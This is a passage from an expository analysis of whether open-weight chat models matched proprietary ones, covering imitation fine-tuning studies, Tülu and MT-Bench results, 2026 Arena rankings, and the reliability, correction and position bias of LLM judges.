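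The raters and the tests also covered different tasks. Gudibande and colleagues removed coding and non-English prompts from the human evaluation because crowd workers could not reliably check the answers. Such prompts made up nearly a third of a random sample of 50 ShareGPT queries, with 16% about coding and 14% not in English.

Gudibande and colleagues list some confounders that could change their conclusions. OpenAI may have trained ChatGPT on some of the test questions, which would inflate its accuracy and exaggerate the gap. A more sophisticated way of choosing training examples might have worked better. The study also tried only one form of imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce answers. A developer could instead have the proprietary model rate answers and then train on the ratings. Zephyr and Starling soon used GPT-4's ratings this way, so the study's results apply less directly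 to them. The results also apply less directly to Guanaco, which had no ChatGPT answers in its fine-tuning data, and they don't rule out parity for an open model with a stronger base. Gudibande and colleagues recommended building better base models as the most promising way to catch up.

### More data and the same MT-Bench score

The MT-Bench paper reports a similar result from a simpler experiment. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on three different versions of the ShareGPT data. One of the resulting models was the small Vicuna trained on 3,000 conversations. To choose those conversations, they clustered the ones with at least three turns written by GPT-4 and took the central one from each cluster.

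| Fine-tuning data for LLaMA-7B | Tokens | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2% | 2.74 |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3% | 5.95 |
| First turn of every conversation | 184 million | 44.1% | 6.04 |
| All conversations in full | 370 million | 47.1% | 6.00 |

The model trained on the full set, which has 77 times as many tokens as the small one, scored almost ten points higher on MMLU but only 0.05 higher on MT-Bench. Judged by MT-Bench alone, the three fine-tuned models would seem equally good, and there would be no reason to train for longer. Zheng and colleagues wrote that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers without improving MMLU much, and they recommended using both kinds of benchmark.

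However, Gudibande and colleagues found that more ShareGPT data did not improve MMLU scores, while the MMLU column shows a steady rise with more data for Zheng and colleagues, who used the same base model and source of conversations. Differences in training may explain this. The Vicuna models went through their data three times, or five times for the smallest set, while the imitation models went through theirs only once. The largest imitation set was also less than half the size of the full Vicuna set.

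A third group's results support Zheng and colleagues here. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT, which raised its MMLU score from 42.3% to 49.3% and its score on school maths problems from 14.5% to 27.0%. They wrote that imitation data can bring substantial gains if it covers a wide enough range of skills. The claim that imitation closes "little to none" of the gap is therefore too strong as a general rule. The studies agree that preference scores are a poor guide to whether the gap is closing.

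### Tülu

Wang and colleagues, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, set out to test parity claims on a broader range of tasks. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 12 data sets, separately and in combination, and called the models trained on their best combination Tülu. Each model took AlpacaEval, in its first version, along with tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and languages other than English. These are some of the results for the 13B models:

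| Fine-tuning data for LLaMA-13B | MMLU | School maths | Coding | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 28.6 | – |
| Problems with worked solutions | 44.2 | 40.0 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Flan V2 (older language tasks) | 50.6 | 20.0 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Tülu's mixture of seven sets | 49.3 | 40.5 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

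Fine-tuning LLaMA on Open Assistant, the dataset behind Guanaco, gave it a 58.1% win rate on AlpacaEval but raised its MMLU score by one point and its maths score by half a point. Fine-tuning on worked solutions nearly tripled the maths score, yet GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the baseline only 6% of the time. The ShareGPT model scored 14 points higher than Tülu on AlpacaEval, although Tülu solved 50% more maths problems.

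Size made little difference to the win rate. The 13-billion-parameter ShareGPT model beat the 65-billion-parameter Tülu on AlpacaEval, 70.5% to 61.8%. But on the maths problems, the ShareGPT model scored 27.0% and Tülu scored 59.0%.

Wang and colleagues found that the 13B models' win rates had a correlation of 0.96 with the number of different tokens in their answers. They didn't think GPT-4 was judging by length alone, and longer answers may sometimes deserve to win. The example answers in Flan V2 average 31 tokens, and a person who asks for help planning a trip has good reason to reject a one-line reply. But the model trained on Flan V2 had the best MMLU score in the table, so its low win rate reflects the style of its answers much more than its knowledge.

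AlpacaEval reflected ChatGPT's overall lead, with a win rate of 83.6%, 22 points above Tülu-65B's. On tests with checkable answers, the gap was 9 points on MMLU, 17 in maths and 39 in coding. Wang and colleagues wrote that Tülu trailed ChatGPT "in all evaluation settings", but their table shows Tülu ahead by 56.6 to 51.9 on TyDiQA, a test of reading in 11 languages. They also calculated that the best open model on each test reached on average 87% of ChatGPT's score and 73% of GPT-4's. No single model did that well, because the calculation uses whichever open model scored highest on each test.

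Wang and colleagues also recruited 18 researchers and students from their own institutions to judge answers to 332 instructions. Besides choosing between pairs, these raters said whether each answer was acceptable on its own, meaning that it met the request, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. AlpacaEval had placed the 7B Tülu above a 65B model trained only on human-written data, 48.6% to 43.4%, but the raters found the 65B model's answers acceptable more often. Those answers were plainer, and asking only which of two answers is better can easily miss that more of them were acceptable.

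Training a model directly on preferences can raise its score from an LLM judge while lowering some of its scores on tests with checkable answers. The follow-up paper, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), gives results for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 before and after DPO, the method used for Zephyr. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%, almost exactly GPT-4's score on that version. TyDiQA fell from 53.6 to 35.8 and maths from 73.0 to 71.5, while MMLU barely changed, from 67.3 to 67.8. The average over all seven tests fell, even though it includes AlpacaEval.

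The MMLU figure also shows real progress. In their earlier study, Wang and colleagues measured 67.9 for ChatGPT and 82.4 for GPT-4. If the test was run the same way in both papers, an open-weight model had matched ChatGPT on MMLU by November 2023. It was still well behind ChatGPT in coding, at 68.9 against 88.4, yet on AlpacaEval it was level with GPT-4, a much stronger model.

### Leaked questions and different tasks

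Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, could explain some of the disagreement between tests and judges. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what ChatGPT trained on. If its training data included MMLU or HumanEval, its scores would overstate its ability and its lead over the open models. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they reply that human raters and GPT-4 also put ChatGPT well ahead of Tülu on prompts less likely to have leaked.

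Comparisons that leave out ChatGPT answer this objection better. The two Vicuna-7B models with almost equal MT-Bench scores differ by ten points on MMLU. The 13B ShareGPT model and Tülu-65B also come from the same family of base models. Leaks could still play a smaller part. If ChatGPT users pasted exam questions into conversations they later shared, the larger Vicuna training set would contain more of them. But contamination of the proprietary models can't explain why the open models rank in a different order on the two kinds of test.

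Differences in the tasks explain more. MT-Bench's category results show this well because GPT-4 judged all of them. Each model's score in a category is its average win rate against the other five models in the study. GPT-3.5 led Vicuna-13B by 46 points in maths, 20 in extracting information from a text and 18 in coding, but by only about six in science and the humanities. The two models could reasonably have seemed similar to a student who mostly wanted history explained, but not to a programmer.

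So a preference measure can reveal a gap in maths if it includes enough maths questions and reports their results separately. But task mix is only part of the explanation. GPT-3.5 also led by 21 points in roleplay, which has no checkable answers, so the open model's weaknesses weren't confined to exam subjects. And the actor-critic answer was factually wrong in response to an ordinary request for an explanation, a common kind of prompt in preference tests.

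Benchmark results also depend on the choice of tasks. Training on worked maths solutions is good preparation for a maths test, but it made LLaMA worse at coding. Developers can raise their scores on published tests by training for them, without making a more useful assistant, just as they can raise a win rate by training on GPT-4's ratings. Wang and colleagues therefore argue for using a wide set of tests alongside preference scores.

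### Where the open models stand in 2026

Arena still ranks many models from 2023, so its current table can be used to check the early claims. That table, published on 22 November (Arena, 2026), covers 427 models and draws on 9.2 million votes. The two listed versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo rank 346th and 356th. Starling-7B is 379th, Vicuna-13B 393rd, Zephyr-7B 399th and Guanaco-33B 402nd. Llama-2-Chat-70B, which both Starling and Zephyr had beaten on MT-Bench, is 378th, one place above Starling and 21 above Zephyr. These are ranks without scores, and neighbouring models may be practically equal, but they suggest that Arena's voters rated the early open models less favourably than GPT-4 did as a judge.

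One early MT-Bench result held up in Arena. Vicuna-13B and Google's PaLM-Chat-Bison-001 had almost identical MT-Bench scores in June 2023, and Arena now ranks Vicuna three places above an entry listed as PaLM 2, the family that included the Google model.

Some small open models now rank above the original GPT-4 of March 2023 in crowd votes. Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model with four billion parameters, is in 295th place, 12 places above GPT-4. IBM's Granite 4.2 3B is two places above GPT-4. Models this small are unlikely to hold as much factual knowledge as GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on MMLU, even though developers have learned to get more out of small models. Accuracy depended strongly on model size in the experiments by Gudibande and colleagues. The rankings are therefore a reason to suspect that crowd votes and accuracy still diverge, but proving it would require a knowledge test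 of the same models.

The gap between open and proprietary models has shrunk at the top of the table. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1,527 points, and Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1,481. That 46-point lead gives Gemini an expected win rate of 57% against MiMo. In June 2023, GPT-4 led Vicuna-13B by 166 points, which gave it an expected win rate of 72%.

Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI in Beijing, drew the most attention of any open model in 2026. In July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 had tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) claimed that K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its first place in Arena's "front-end coding tests". Those tests are also decided by blind votes, on web pages and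 apps that the models have built. A good-looking page with a hidden fault can win the vote, so first place is better evidence that people liked K3's web pages than that its code was sound.

K3 is 20th with 1,487 points in Arena's more detailed text table, which lists each model's licence. Gemini's 1,527 points give it an expected win rate of about 56% against K3. A Google model has the same score as K3, and proprietary models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Anthropic are within six points of it. An open-weight model from Z.ai, another Chinese company, has 1,482. On this measure, the best open models are level with many current proprietary ones and a little behind the very best.

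Arena's licence column is a better guide than a company's reputation to whether a particular model is open. Meta and Alibaba became known in this field for open-weight models, but Arena lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and the Alibaba model near K3 as proprietary. K3 has its own licence, while Z.ai uses the MIT licence, a standard one with very few restrictions. When K3 made headlines in mid-July, Moonshot was selling access to it and had only promised to publish the weights by the 27th. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as Vicuna-13B, so few of the people who could run Vicuna on their own hardware could run K3.

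For many customers, price matters more than a small lead in score. Arena puts the median cost of a task at about one cent for Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and 14 cents for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 leads by 28 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 54%.

A small gap in votes can mean that two models are close in ability, or that everyday chat no longer reveals the difference. Scores for proprietary models provide some evidence for the second explanation. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has 1,503 points in its "High" setting. Claude Fable 5.1, which joined the text table in September according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), has 1,502. Seven months of work by a leading laboratory made no visible difference to how often people preferred the answers. If votes reflect so little of that progress, they may reflect just as little of the gap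 between open and proprietary models.

The prompts have changed as well. Since March, Arena has turned one in ten of its ordinary single-model chats into battles, and in May it began to count those votes. According to the changelog, these battles involve longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. If anything, that should make differences between strong models easier to see, so it is unlikely to explain why the gap has narrowed. But it means the 46-point lead in 2026 and the 166-point lead in 2023 come from different mixtures of tasks.

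Other evidence suggests that accuracy has improved too. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models, placed K3 third on its composite Intelligence Index when the model came out in July, ahead of every other open model. Several proprietary developers have released new flagships since then. The company also takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or responding "I don't know". In April, the rate was 39% for Kimi K2.6 and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The previous Kimi model, K2.5, had a rate of 65%. The three-point difference between K2.6 and Opus 4.7 contrasts sharply with the imitation models of 2023, which sounded like ChatGPT but had much less knowledge. It doesn't show that the two models have equal knowledge, because the rate excludes the questions each answered correctly.

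### Arena's factuality score

In July 2026 Arena introduced a leaderboard that addresses the problem Gudibande and colleagues had identified. Arena described it as ranking models by both human preference and factual accuracy. The method extracts claims from a model's answers and checks whether they are true. By default the ranking gives factuality a weight of 25%, and visitors can't change that weight.

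Arena already had style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting. Arena argues that style is a legitimate part of a good answer, since a chat model has to communicate well, and that the main concern is polish that conceals errors. Style control adjusts for polish in every answer, whether or not the answer contains errors, while the factuality check looks for the errors themselves. In the actor-critic example, the factuality check should penalize the imitator's false statements about REINFORCE and leave ChatGPT's similar-looking list largely unaffected.

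Ranking models by factuality alone would reward empty answers, because a model that makes no claims can't make a false one. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* acknowledges this weakness in the check and gives the example of choosing between a long, helpful response that is 90% true and a very short one that is entirely true. Most people would want the first unless the stakes were extremely high. Arena also calls the verification "very pedantic", which suggests that it penalises slips an ordinary reader would forgive.

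The 25% weight on factuality is a compromise between these concerns, and preference still counts for more. If Arena takes a weighted average of the two scores on a common scale, a model that is 30 points behind on preference needs a 90-point lead on factuality to tie. A customer who wants a model for legal research might reasonably choose a much higher weight for factuality than someone who wants help with a wedding speech. Arena found the models least factual on legal and government questions, largely factual in maths, and reasonably factual in software, medicine and science.

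## How often does a model judge agree with people?

A parity claim based on GPT-4's verdicts assumes that GPT-4 and people prefer the same answers. The abstract of the MT-Bench paper reports "over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans". That figure excludes more than a third of the votes and is an average over models of very different strength. For models of similar strength, agreement falls to about 70%.

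### What "over 80%" counts

Zheng and colleagues collected answers to the 80 MT-Bench questions from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, at about $35 an hour, and called them experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers. Each expert compared pairs of anonymous answers to at least 20 questions, and together they cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged all the pairs under similar instructions. Agreement here is the probability that GPT-4 and a randomly chosen expert give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

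GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and if its verdict changed with the order, Zheng and colleagues counted a tie. These are the results for first turns (second turns came out almost the same):

| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties and inconsistent verdicts dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert | 66% of 1,343 votes | 85% of 859 votes |
| Two experts | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| An expert and the experts' majority choice | 81% of 892 | 90% of 631 |
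| Chance | 33% | 50% |

The headline figure comes from the right-hand column, which keeps 64% of the votes that GPT-4 and the experts could be compared on. The two columns together imply that GPT-4 and the expert agreed on only about a third of the other 484. Ties would be common between two equally good models, so the headline figure leaves out some of the votes most relevant to a claim of parity. The experts may also have seen more ties than they reported, because they were asked to use the tie button sparingly. They could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident, which probably raised agreement a little in both columns.

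Excluding ties makes weak judges look almost as good as strong ones. Zheng and colleagues repeated the study on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with the visitors 87% of the time, Claude-v1 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed 64% of the time and the other two 53% and 54%. Claude and GPT-3.5 reached a firm verdict less often, so excluding ties removed more of their failures from the count.

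In both columns of the table, GPT-4 agrees with the experts more often than the experts agree with one another. Zheng and colleagues explain that the arithmetic favours GPT-4, so this doesn't show that it is a better judge than a person. If three experts vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, while a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three experts. The third row gives the highest agreement any judge could reach, by choosing the majority's answer every time. GPT-4 was five points below that maximum without ties and 15 points below it with them.

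When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably missed a real fault in an answer, but others may just have found GPT-4 persuasive, and the two can't be told apart from the study's results.

### Agreement between close models

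Zheng and colleagues plotted GPT-4's agreement with people for each of the 15 pairs of six models against the difference in the two models' win rates. Leaving out ties, agreement was nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs and about 70% for the closest, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against LLaMA-13B, raise the average. A parity claim is about two models that are supposed to be nearly equal, so the 70% figure is more relevant than the average.

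Some of this drop is unavoidable, since people also disagree about answers of similar quality. If voters split 55 to 45 on every question, no judge could match more than 55% of their votes.

A judge that often disagrees with people can still produce the right win rate if its errors cancel out. Suppose people compare an open model with a proprietary one 100 times and prefer each 50 times, and the judge disagrees on 30 of the comparisons. If 15 of those errors favour each model, the open model's win rate under the judge is still 50%. If all 30 favour the open model, its win rate rises to 80%. The judge agrees with people 70% of the time in both cases, so we can't tell from the agreement rate whether the win rate is right.

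### Rank correlation and Arena-Hard

Developers of automatic benchmarks often cite a rank correlation with the arena, as AlpacaEval's do. It measures how closely two leaderboards put the same models in the same order. The usual version, Spearman's, is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two leaderboards. A value of 1 means identical order.

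If a benchmark ranks 40 models but swaps each pair of neighbours, putting the second-best model first, the best second, the fourth-best third and so on, every rank difference d is 1 and the correlation is still 0.996. If it reverses the order within each group of five, the correlation is 0.97. The formula squares the differences, so it mostly penalises large misplacements, which a benchmark avoids if it can separate GPT-4 from LLaMA-13B. With only six models, swapping neighbours would lower the correlation to 0.83. A long table with many weak models can therefore show a very high correlation even if the benchmark can't order the few models a buyer is choosing between.

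Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that raw verdicts from LLM judges can distort the ranking that human votes produce in Chatbot Arena.

Li, Chiang and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the arena, responded in 2024 with Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark of difficult prompts drawn from the arena and scored by an LLM judge. The judge writes its own answer to each prompt before analysing the two models' answers and giving a verdict. Hard prompts should reveal differences between models that don't show up on easy ones. The team also proposed judging benchmarks by separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. A benchmark with wide intervals has low separability even if its ranking closely matches the arena's.

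Separability is also an average over pairs, so it has some of the same weakness. Ten models make 45 pairs. If the intervals overlap for nine of those pairs, separability is 80%, but the nine could be every pair of adjacent models in the ranking. Separability also measures precision, and a precise result can be wrong. A judge that always rewards longer answers would clearly separate a wordy model from a terse one, whichever was better. For a claim about two particular models, it is more useful to know whether their own intervals overlap and whether people rank them in the same order as the judge.

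### JudgeBench

So far the standard has been human preference, which is a poor one if people can't tell which answer is right. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is wrong. They argue that a judge should first check whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and consider style only if both answers pass. For example, if a model is asked for the capital of Spain, the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't address the question.

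To build the test, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each. They kept the questions on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Since GPT-4o wrote both, a judge gets little help from differences in style. The 350 pairs cover general knowledge (154), reasoning (98), maths (56) and coding (42). These are some of the results with Arena-Hard's judging prompt:

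| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open-weight) | 55.8% | 54.1% | 69.6% | 50.0% | 56.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

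Tan and colleagues use stricter scoring than their description of GPT-4o as only slightly better than random guessing suggests. They show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and give credit only if it picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. A judge that guessed once per pair and kept the same answer in both orders would score 50%. One that guessed separately for each order would score 25%, and one that always picked the first answer would score zero.

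DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both released in January 2025, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They did far better than the others except on knowledge, where even o3-mini was wrong or inconsistent on about a third of the pairs. Reasoning at length helps a judge find a bug, but it doesn't supply facts the model never learned. Much stronger models have come out since, so today's best judges probably score above 81%.

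Judging was about as hard as answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions itself and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-4o's two scores were also within two points of each other. In coding, though, all four models Tan and colleagues tested on both tasks were better at solving than at judging. A judge is therefore unlikely to help much on questions that are too hard for it, and those may be the ones where a strong proprietary model leads.

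A judge's score also depends on which model wrote the answers it compares. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the pairs instead of GPT-4o, Claude's score as a judge fell to 44.8%, while GPT-4o scored 53.9%, almost as high as on its own pairs. Claude was much worse at spotting its own mistakes than GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o overtook it.

### Correcting the win rate

If a judge's errors are known, they can be subtracted. Lee and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs two error rates, which come from a calibration set, a sample of comparisons that both people and the judge have decided. Sensitivity, a, is the share of the model's true wins (the comparisons people award to it) that the judge also awards to it. Specificity, b, is the share of its true losses that the judge also counts as losses. The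 judge's observed win rate is then

observed = a × true + (1 − b) × (1 − true),

and rearranging gives

true = (observed + b − 1) / (a + b − 1).

Lee and colleagues illustrate their method with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7. If people prefer an open model to its proprietary rival in 40% of comparisons, this judge picks the open model in 90% of those (36% of all comparisons) and in 30% of the rest (18%). The observed win rate is 54%, so the open model appears slightly ahead even though people usually prefer its rival. The correction gives (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.4, the true win rate.

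Even a judge that favours neither side can make two models look more evenly matched than they are, because random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.8, a true win rate of 30% appears as 38%, and 40% appears as 44%.

The correction makes the result less precise because it divides by a + b − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. The smaller this number is, the more the correction magnifies any error in the measured rates. In the example above, suppose the calibration set has 200 comparisons, 100 that people awarded to each side, and the judge decides an unlimited number of others. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected 40% a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to just under 50%, which only barely rules out parity.

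Lee and colleagues tried the method on arena votes for six models from 2023, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The raw win rates were biased for all six, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Error rates that differ between models

Human labels are expensive, so measuring a judge's error rates once and using them to correct its results for every model saves money. This works if the error rates are the same for every model, even when some models win far more often than others. If the rates differ, the correction can make a comparison between models less accurate.

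Suppose people and a model judge both compare a proprietary model and an open one with the same baseline. The judge has the same error rates as before on the proprietary model's answers. But the open model has learned a style the judge favors, so the judge also awards it half of the comparisons that people gave to the baseline.

| | Proprietary model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate | 60% | 50% |
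| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.9 and 0.5 |
| Observed win rate | 66% | 70% |
| Corrected with the proprietary model's error rates | 60% | 67% |

The open model is ten points behind, but the judge puts it four points ahead, and the shared correction widens that false lead to seven points. Correcting the open model's result with its own error rates would give the right answer, 50%.

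*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with two open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges marked the models' answers right or wrong on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Because the benchmark has an answer key, the true accuracy was known. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind. With a second judge, the corrected deficit was 21.8 points. In every case, the confidence interval was entirely on the wrong side of zero. Mistral Large was barely better than chance at marking Gemma's biology answers (a + b − 1 was 0.09) and considerably better at marking Qwen's (0.38).

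Correcting each model separately removed the confident error, but with Mistral Large the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference. It starts from the human labels for a model and adjusts them according to how the judge's verdicts differ between the unlabelled and labelled answers. The adjustment gets less weight when the judge is worse. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, though by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

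The maths results are closer to a typical parity claim. Gemma and Qwen were only 0.3 points apart, and a test found no clear sign that the judge's error rates differed between them. Both judges' raw scores still put Gemma about four points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. The shared correction widened the gap to six to nine points, while PPI++ brought it within a point of zero.

Fiedler's models were both open, so the study doesn't show how judges treat open and proprietary models. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence, using arena votes on Claude Opus 4 and three opponents. As a judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a sensitivity of 0.82 and a specificity of 0.64 when the opponent was the proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the opponent was the open-weight Qwen3-235B, its sensitivity was 0.64 and its specificity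 was 0.50. Each rate is based on only about 20 or 25 votes, so the difference could be due to chance.

Voters chose Claude in 45% of its battles with Qwen3. With the error rates that Chen and colleagues measured, GPT-4o-mini would choose Claude in about 62% of them and GPT-5.2 in about 56%. Both judges underrated Qwen3, the open model, whereas one would expect judges to overrate open models based on the imitation models of 2023. No single correction therefore works for all judges.

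*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that builds the error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of answers. Fiedler mostly advises researchers on what to report, including whether a score is raw or corrected, whether they calibrated the judge separately for each model, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals. If those rates are poor or differ a lot, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim, and warns against picking whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

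### How much human labelling can a judge save?

All of these corrections need human labels, which researchers could instead use to estimate the win rate directly. In the worked example, 200 human votes alone would give an interval of about 33% to 47%, narrower than the 30% to 50% from using the same votes to calibrate a judge.

Lee and colleagues worked out when human labels are better used to calibrate a judge than to measure the win rate directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true win rate is 50%, both must be at least about 85% for calibration to be the better use. GPT-4's agreement with experts on MT-Bench, excluding ties, was also about 85%. If sensitivity and specificity were 70%, the agreement figure for closely matched models, calibrating the judge would take about five times as many human labels as asking people directly for the same precision.

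None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on arena votes was good enough to reduce the number of human labels needed, though the stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came closer. PPI++ limits the harm from a poor judge by relying mainly on the human labels, but it doesn't seem to have saved many labels on the arena votes either. Chen and colleagues labelled 10% of each set, or 41 to 49 votes, and got 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide. By the standard formula, those human votes alone would have given an interval about 25 points wide.

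On AlpacaEval, whose simple instructions are easier to judge than arena prompts, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough to save labels.

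## Does the order of the answers change the winner?

An LLM judge comparing two answers may prefer one because of where it appears in the prompt, a tendency called position bias. Researchers measure it by asking for each verdict twice, swapping the answers the second time. If the judge picks the first answer both times, its verdicts conflict, because each favors a different model.

The parity claims for Zephyr and Starling relied on MT-Bench scores, which order can't affect because the judge marks one answer at a time. The claims for Vicuna and Guanaco came from prompts that contained both answers, so they were open to order bias. Guanaco's score as a percentage of ChatGPT's moved by five points when its developers swapped the order.

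### Two answers from the same model

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

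The remaining replies were in the wrong format. A judge that chose at random would give the same verdict in both orders half the time, so a reversal doesn't by itself prove position bias. The uneven split between the last two columns is better evidence. Claude-v1 also favoured the label "Assistant A". When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2% and it began to favour the second answer.

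The judges' prompt already included an instruction not to let the order of the answers influence their decision. A shorter prompt that omitted this instruction and the request for an explanation lowered GPT-4's consistency only to 62.5%.

This was a hard test, because even people could not always tell the two answers apart. When the answers came from different models, GPT-4 was consistent on 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, 73.8% between GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B, and 67.5% between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. For models of similar strength, its consistency was not much better than for two answers from the same model. In one comparison of GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, on business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 called whichever answer came first more detailed and gave plausible reasons in both orders.

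Consistency also varied by subject, from 86% in maths and coding to 42% in writing and 36% in the humanities. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, as GPT-4's marking of maths answers had shown.

### Vicuna against ChatGPT, in both orders

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) swapped the order of the answers in the comparison behind Vicuna's "90%" claim. They used the same 80 questions and the same style of prompt, with GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges.

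| Judge | Vicuna's opponent | Vicuna's win rate when first | Vicuna's win rate when second | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 37 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 66 of 80 |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 4 of 80 |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 42 of 80 |

With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 66 questions when Vicuna's answer came second and on two when it came first. Choosing the order could therefore make Vicuna look far better or far worse than ChatGPT. The effect was smaller with GPT-4 as the judge, but Vicuna still won more than half the time in one order and less than a quarter of the time in the other.

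Averaged over both orders, Vicuna's win rate is 37.5% with GPT-4 as the judge and 42.5% with ChatGPT as the judge. The results differ by only five points, even though the two judges favored opposite positions.

ChatGPT favoured the second answer here, but GPT-3.5, the model behind it, favoured the first in the MT-Bench test. The prompts and questions differed, and perhaps the model version did too. A researcher therefore can't measure a judge's position bias once and correct every later result by the same amount.

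When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Alpaca, swapping the order of the answers hardly changed its verdicts. Wang and colleagues found that swapping often reversed the verdict when GPT-4's scores for the two answers were within a point of each other, but rarely when they were at least three points apart. Position bias is therefore strongest when the scores are close, which is also when a claim that two models are equally good would be most plausible.

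### Shuffling, swapping and ties

The remedy that needs the fewest calls to the judge is to pick the order at random for each question, as AlpacaEval does. Zheng and colleagues consider this effective on a large scale, but in their own study they more cautiously judged each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the verdict reversed. This doubles the number of calls. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) applies the same rule with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

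Both methods stop a model from benefiting from the position of its answer, but they can make two models look closer than they are. Suppose an open model and a proprietary one answer 100 questions, and people prefer the open model's answer on 40 of them. The judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 40 questions, picking the open model on 16 and the proprietary one on 24. On the other 60, it picks whichever answer comes first.

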